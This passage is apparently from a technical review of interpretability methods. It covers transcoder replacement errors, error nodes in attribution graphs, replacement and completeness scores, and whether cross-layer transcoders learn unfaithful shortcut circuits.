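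### Replacing attention as well

All of these replacement models keep the original attention sublayers, so the 50% match is for a model in which a large part of the computation is still original. Ameisen and colleagues suggest attention replacement layers as future work. None of the experiments above measures the loss from replacing every MLP and every attention sublayer together.

Splicing in a dictionary for each attention output would only partly answer the question. The original heads would still determine which tokens to attend to and what information to move, and the dictionaries would just rewrite the result as a sparse code. A true replacement would have to compute both the attention pattern and the output from the sublayer's input, much as a transcoder computes an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

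When spliced into Gemma-7B one at a time, the MLP dictionaries at layers 6, 13 and 20 have an average delta loss of 0.017 nats, and the one at the last layer has a delta loss of 0.22 nats. If the first 27 layers all matched that average and the losses added up, replacing every MLP output would add roughly 0.7 nats. The same calculation for attention, excluding the last layer, gives about 0.26 nats more. Both estimates could be far too low, because the early layers may be harder to replace and later dictionaries would receive activations altered by earlier ones.

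*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* covers attention by decomposing the model's weights instead of its activations. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

where $U_c$ and $V_c$ are vectors. Training favours pieces of which only a few are needed on any one input, so that removing the others changes the output little. Since attention and MLPs both use weight matrices, the same method works for both, and the attention patterns come from the decomposed weights as well. In a model with 67 million parameters, it achieved a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. It isn't yet clear whether this would hold in a much larger model.

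Gemma Scope's dictionaries would allow a more direct measurement in Gemma 2 2B, by splicing in all the MLP dictionaries, then all the attention dictionaries, then both sets together. If the delta loss with both sets were well above the sum of the other two, errors in each kind of sublayer would be making the other kind harder to replace, and extrapolating from MLPs alone would underestimate the loss from replacing the whole model.

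## What do replacement errors mean for circuit analysis?

Circuit analysis traces how features influence one another to explain why a model produced a particular output. Because of replacement errors, a model that runs on dictionaries alone often produces a different output from the one being explained. Most circuit methods therefore keep whatever the dictionaries miss as separate terms, called error nodes. This preserves the output but leaves part of the computation unexplained, so a circuit can look more complete than it is.

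### How a local replacement model matches the original

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for a single prompt in three steps:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, the factors by which its normalisation steps divide, and every MLP's output $y$ at each token position.
2. They replace each MLP with its transcoder estimate $\hat y$ and compute the error $y - \hat y$.
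3. They add this error back as a constant, and hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

Each MLP position then outputs $\hat y + (y - \hat y) = y$, so every later layer receives exactly the original activations and the final output is also unchanged.

With these parts frozen, each latent's threshold is the only remaining nonlinear step. A latent's value before the threshold is a sum of contributions from token embeddings, earlier latents and error nodes. These contributions are the edges of what the team calls an attribution graph. An error node's value is recorded rather than computed from other nodes, so it has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Tracing a cause backwards therefore stops there.

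The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features explain the output, since even a transcoder that always output zero would achieve it.

A better test is to intervene so that the input to an MLP $M$ changes from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The original MLP's output changes by $M(x+\delta) - M(x)$. In the local replacement model, which uses a transcoder $T$, the output changes by $T(x+\delta) - T(x)$ because the error term stays fixed. If the transcoder always output zero, the output would not change at all.

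Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 leaves an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so most of the mismatch was in the effect's direction rather than its size. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, especially in size, and was worse for larger dictionaries even though they reconstruct better. They suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size.

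### Removing the error nodes

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without error nodes. They used autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and wrote each activation as the exact sum $x = \hat x + \epsilon(x)$. Each latent and error vector $\epsilon$ is a node in their circuits.

Their four tasks test whether the model makes a verb agree with its subject: in a simple sentence ("The parents"), within a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") and across a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"). Each prompt has a partner whose subject differs in number. The measure $m$ is the difference between the model's log probabilities for the two verb forms.

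A node matters if giving it its value from the partner prompt changes $m$. Testing every node separately would take too long, so the team estimated the effect from a gradient:

$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{partner}} - a_{\text{original}})$$

They averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values, because a single gradient underestimates effects in early layers. The nodes with the largest estimated effects form the circuit $C$. To test it, they replaced every node outside $C$ with its average value over the dataset and computed

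$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the full model's result and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every node at its average. They left the first third of each circuit out of this test, because early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

With dictionaries, about 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 explained most of it in Gemma 2 2B. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to explain half of it. But this comparison favours the dictionaries, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron.

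Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how well even large circuits could perform. Removing only the MLP and attention error nodes did less harm. This fits the results for single splices and for stacks, where residual-stream dictionaries usually raise the loss most.

The case against building circuits from neurons also looks weaker now. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on the same agreement benchmark. Neurons are part of the original model, so a circuit built from them needs no error nodes for the MLPs.

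In *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*, a team from the research programme AI Safety Camp repeated the relative-clause test on Gemma 2 2B. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.83, but some sentences had extreme scores because the model barely preferred either verb, which put the denominator near zero. When the team kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the model clearly preferred the correct verb, average faithfulness fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the rest, so the average doesn't mean that it explained half of each computation. The team chose nodes with the single-gradient estimate, which takes less compute, so the original circuits might do better on the same sentences.

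### What do error nodes contain?

To see what the residual-stream errors contribute, the same team replaced the error nodes at the last token with their averages in every layer except the final two, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values, which brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.9, depending on the version of the experiment.

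The earlier errors therefore seem to matter largely because the model uses them to compute features that later dictionaries do capture. Restoring the performance took many features, although the team had first guessed that a single "plural subject" feature at layer 18 would be enough.

They prefer the explanation that several layers each write part of a feature, and that a residual-stream dictionary detects it only once it is complete. He et al. made a similar conjecture about sublayer outputs in Llama. Alternatively, the errors could contain ordinary features that the dictionaries never learned. They find this less natural, because about a dozen dictionaries in a row would have to miss something as common as verb agreement.

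The errors must contain some information about the subject, because swapping in the error from the partner sentence pushed the model towards the other verb form. A reader's suggestion that the errors merely keep activations within the range that later layers can handle therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by splitting each error into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a remainder. Engels and colleagues' results suggest that the predictable part contains features the dictionary failed to learn, while the remainder may come from the dictionary itself. If restoring only the predictable part recovered most of the performance, that would favour the explanations based on missing or partly written features.

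A small error node may also have a large effect on the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that split a model's vector for a concept into two parts. Swapping the smaller part, which had 6–7% of the variance, for the matching part of another concept put the new concept among the top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the larger part did so in only 5%. The experiment didn't test whether dictionaries miss the smaller part, but a dictionary that missed it could have a low FVU and still lose most of what affects the output.

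Errors tend to be a bigger problem on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't tell what had activated the features behind the model's refusal. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a review by researchers from several labs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report that they often can't trace the important circuits because there are too many error nodes.

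### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph goes through features. Both start from the edge weights $A_{v,u}$, the effect of node $u$ on node $v$. Zhuo and colleagues set out the calculation, which follows Ameisen and colleagues. First, each node's incoming weights are made positive and scaled to sum to 1:

$$\hat A_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}$$

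The influence of a path is the product of the weights along it. Adding up all paths between each pair of nodes gives

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I$$

If $t$ is the output and $E$ is the set of token embeddings, then

$$\text{replacement score} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}$$

Every path starts at either an embedding or an error node, so one minus this score is the share of influence that starts at error nodes.

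The completeness score looks at one step at a time. Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that comes directly from features and embeddings. Completeness is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output:

$$\text{completeness score} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

The sums cover the features and the output itself, which has a weight of 1.

Suppose a graph is a single chain of five steps from an embedding to the output, and each node gets 90% of its input from the previous step and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.90, but the replacement score is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Error nodes can therefore supply little of the input at each step and still leave little more than half of the influence traceable to the prompt.

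Zhuo and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B-Base are close to this example. They averaged both scores over 100 prompts where the next token was fairly hard to predict but the model got it right. The last column of the table below gives the number of steps $n$ at which completeness to the power $n$ equals the replacement score.

| Cross-layer transcoder | Latents per token, all layers | Completeness | Replacement | Equivalent steps |
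|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 0.902 | 0.617 | 4.7 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 0.897 | 0.589 | 4.9 |
| TopK with a fixed number per layer | 360 | 0.894 | 0.577 | 4.9 |
| TopK with a budget shared across a batch | 289 | 0.889 | 0.578 | 4.7 |

Letting the latents move between layers raised completeness by only 0.008 but the replacement score by 0.040, because small improvements at each step accumulate over nearly five steps.

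Path length can make an even bigger difference. On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Completeness is almost the same, but the replacement scores correspond to paths of 2.2 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 4.0 for the per-layer ones. On a different prompt, they measured average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7. So the cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score seems to come mainly from having fewer steps at which error can enter.

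Neither score measures how well the transcoders would run without error nodes. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction in the table (an FVU of 32%) but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to JumpReLU's larger number of active latents, which gives influence more paths through features. Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders to match GPT-2's predictions when all of them run together. This improved the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20 but worsened the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

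The absolute values in the formula can also make features look more important than they are. Suppose six features each add 1 to a node's input, four each subtract 1, and an error node adds 2. The features add 2 overall, so half of the net input comes from the error node. But by absolute value, the features contribute 10 out of 12, or 83%. An error node's share can't be inflated this way because the node enters the formula as a single term.

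Researchers usually simplify a graph before they study it, which lowers the scores further because the nodes they remove count as errors. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the default simplification to 55 nodes reduced it to 0.70. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score the diagrams in their paper, which show even fewer nodes.

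### Do cross-layer transcoders skip real steps?

Shorter paths accumulate less error and are easier to read, but they may leave out steps that the original model takes. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features at layer 1. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph didn't show. They acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful here.

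*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues, 2026) argues that training rewards this kind of shortcut. Suppose a model computes B from A at one layer, then C from B at a later one. The transcoder needs latents that detect A in order to reproduce B. To reproduce C, it can either use new latents that detect B or let the latents for A write C directly.

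TopK doesn't penalize the shortcut, because it limits only the number of active latents. JumpReLU transcoders usually also penalize the size of what a latent writes, but they measure it as the length of all the latent's decoder vectors concatenated. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated length is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate latents that each write one of those vectors would have a total length of 4, so a single latent that writes to all four layers is penalized less.

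The team tested the argument by building a small network with a known mechanism. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if the inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$, which is active only when $a = 1$ and $b = -1$. The second layer has one neuron, which adds the four outputs and subtracts 1, so it is active only when both XORs are true.

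The team trained a cross-layer transcoder and per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both kinds reconstructed the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoders recovered the second step. With enough pressure towards sparsity, however, the cross-layer transcoder used no latents in the second layer. Instead, eight latents in the first layer acted as a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer.

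If reconstruction is perfect, the error nodes are empty, so the replacement and completeness scores would both be 1 even for a circuit that misses half of the mechanism. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal of interpretability research, makes the more general point that a transcoder can match a model's activations and still compute them differently.

The evidence from real models is less clear. In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder accounted for nearly all the influence on the output, while in per-layer transcoders the influence was spread fairly evenly across layers.

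We would expect this imbalance if cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but also if they correctly represent a persistent feature once, at the layer where it first appears. The imbalance isn't universal, since Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder for Qwen3-8B used the most latents at layer 16.

Lange and colleagues also examined how Gemma 2 2B completes a line of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". Per-layer transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs and for words related to selling. The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation, with strong connections from the earliest layers. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead. This is good evidence that the general features affect the output, but the team accepts that it can't rule out the cross-layer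 account without knowing the model's true mechanism.

One reader objected that a single layer could compute the toy function, so a one-layer explanation might be acceptable. Lange replied that the real network uses two steps, and that a transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task. Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and proposed testing the toy transcoders on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange liked the idea but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement, since two different mechanisms can give the same answer on every input.

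The team's preferred remedy is to penalise each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to four layers incurs four times the penalty of writing to one. In the most relevant reply, a reader who had tried this on Qwen3 reported little difference in how active latents were spread across layers. The trial was informal, but it suggests that the joined penalty may not be the main cause of the imbalance. Limiting each latent to the next few layers would prevent the longest shortcuts more directly, though it would also split up features that really do persist.

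For a particular circuit, researchers can block the path that carries the earlier layer's output to the later layer. If the behaviour persists, the two layers were probably adding to the same feature, and a single latent is a fair summary. If the behaviour breaks, the later layer depended on the earlier result, and the circuit should include both steps.

### Which conclusions survive large errors?

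Conclusions hold up best when researchers have confirmed the effect by changing a feature in the original model. Marks and colleagues give a practical example that doesn't depend on what the error nodes contained. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifiers learned to rely on gender. A person then inspected the 67 features in the circuit of the Pythia-70M classifier and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. Removing those features raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 62% to 88%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87% to 54%, close to chance. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect.

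Ameisen and colleagues used a similar approach to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed but the rough size did not, as one would expect if the paths are separate.

Attribution graphs are also useful for deciding what to test. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. But many individual edges could still be wrong, and the interventions were fairly coarse. The team usually changed groups of features together, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and kept attention patterns fixed. Such a test can confirm that a group of features affects the output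 without showing that the effect takes the route in the graph. In Lange and colleagues' toy network, changing A would change C just as the cross-layer circuit predicts, even though the circuit leaves out B.

Claims that a circuit is complete are much weaker. In the agreement tasks, removing a few features eliminated the model's performance even with every error node in place, so those features were necessary. But removing the residual-stream error nodes also did severe damage, so a circuit that shows only the features leaves out something essential.

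Claims that a model does *not* use some intermediate step are especially risky. The step could be inside an error node, skipped by a cross-layer transcoder, or in the attention patterns, which these graphs take as given. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the attention case with a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Better MLP transcoders wouldn't help, because the missing step is in the computation of the attention pattern.
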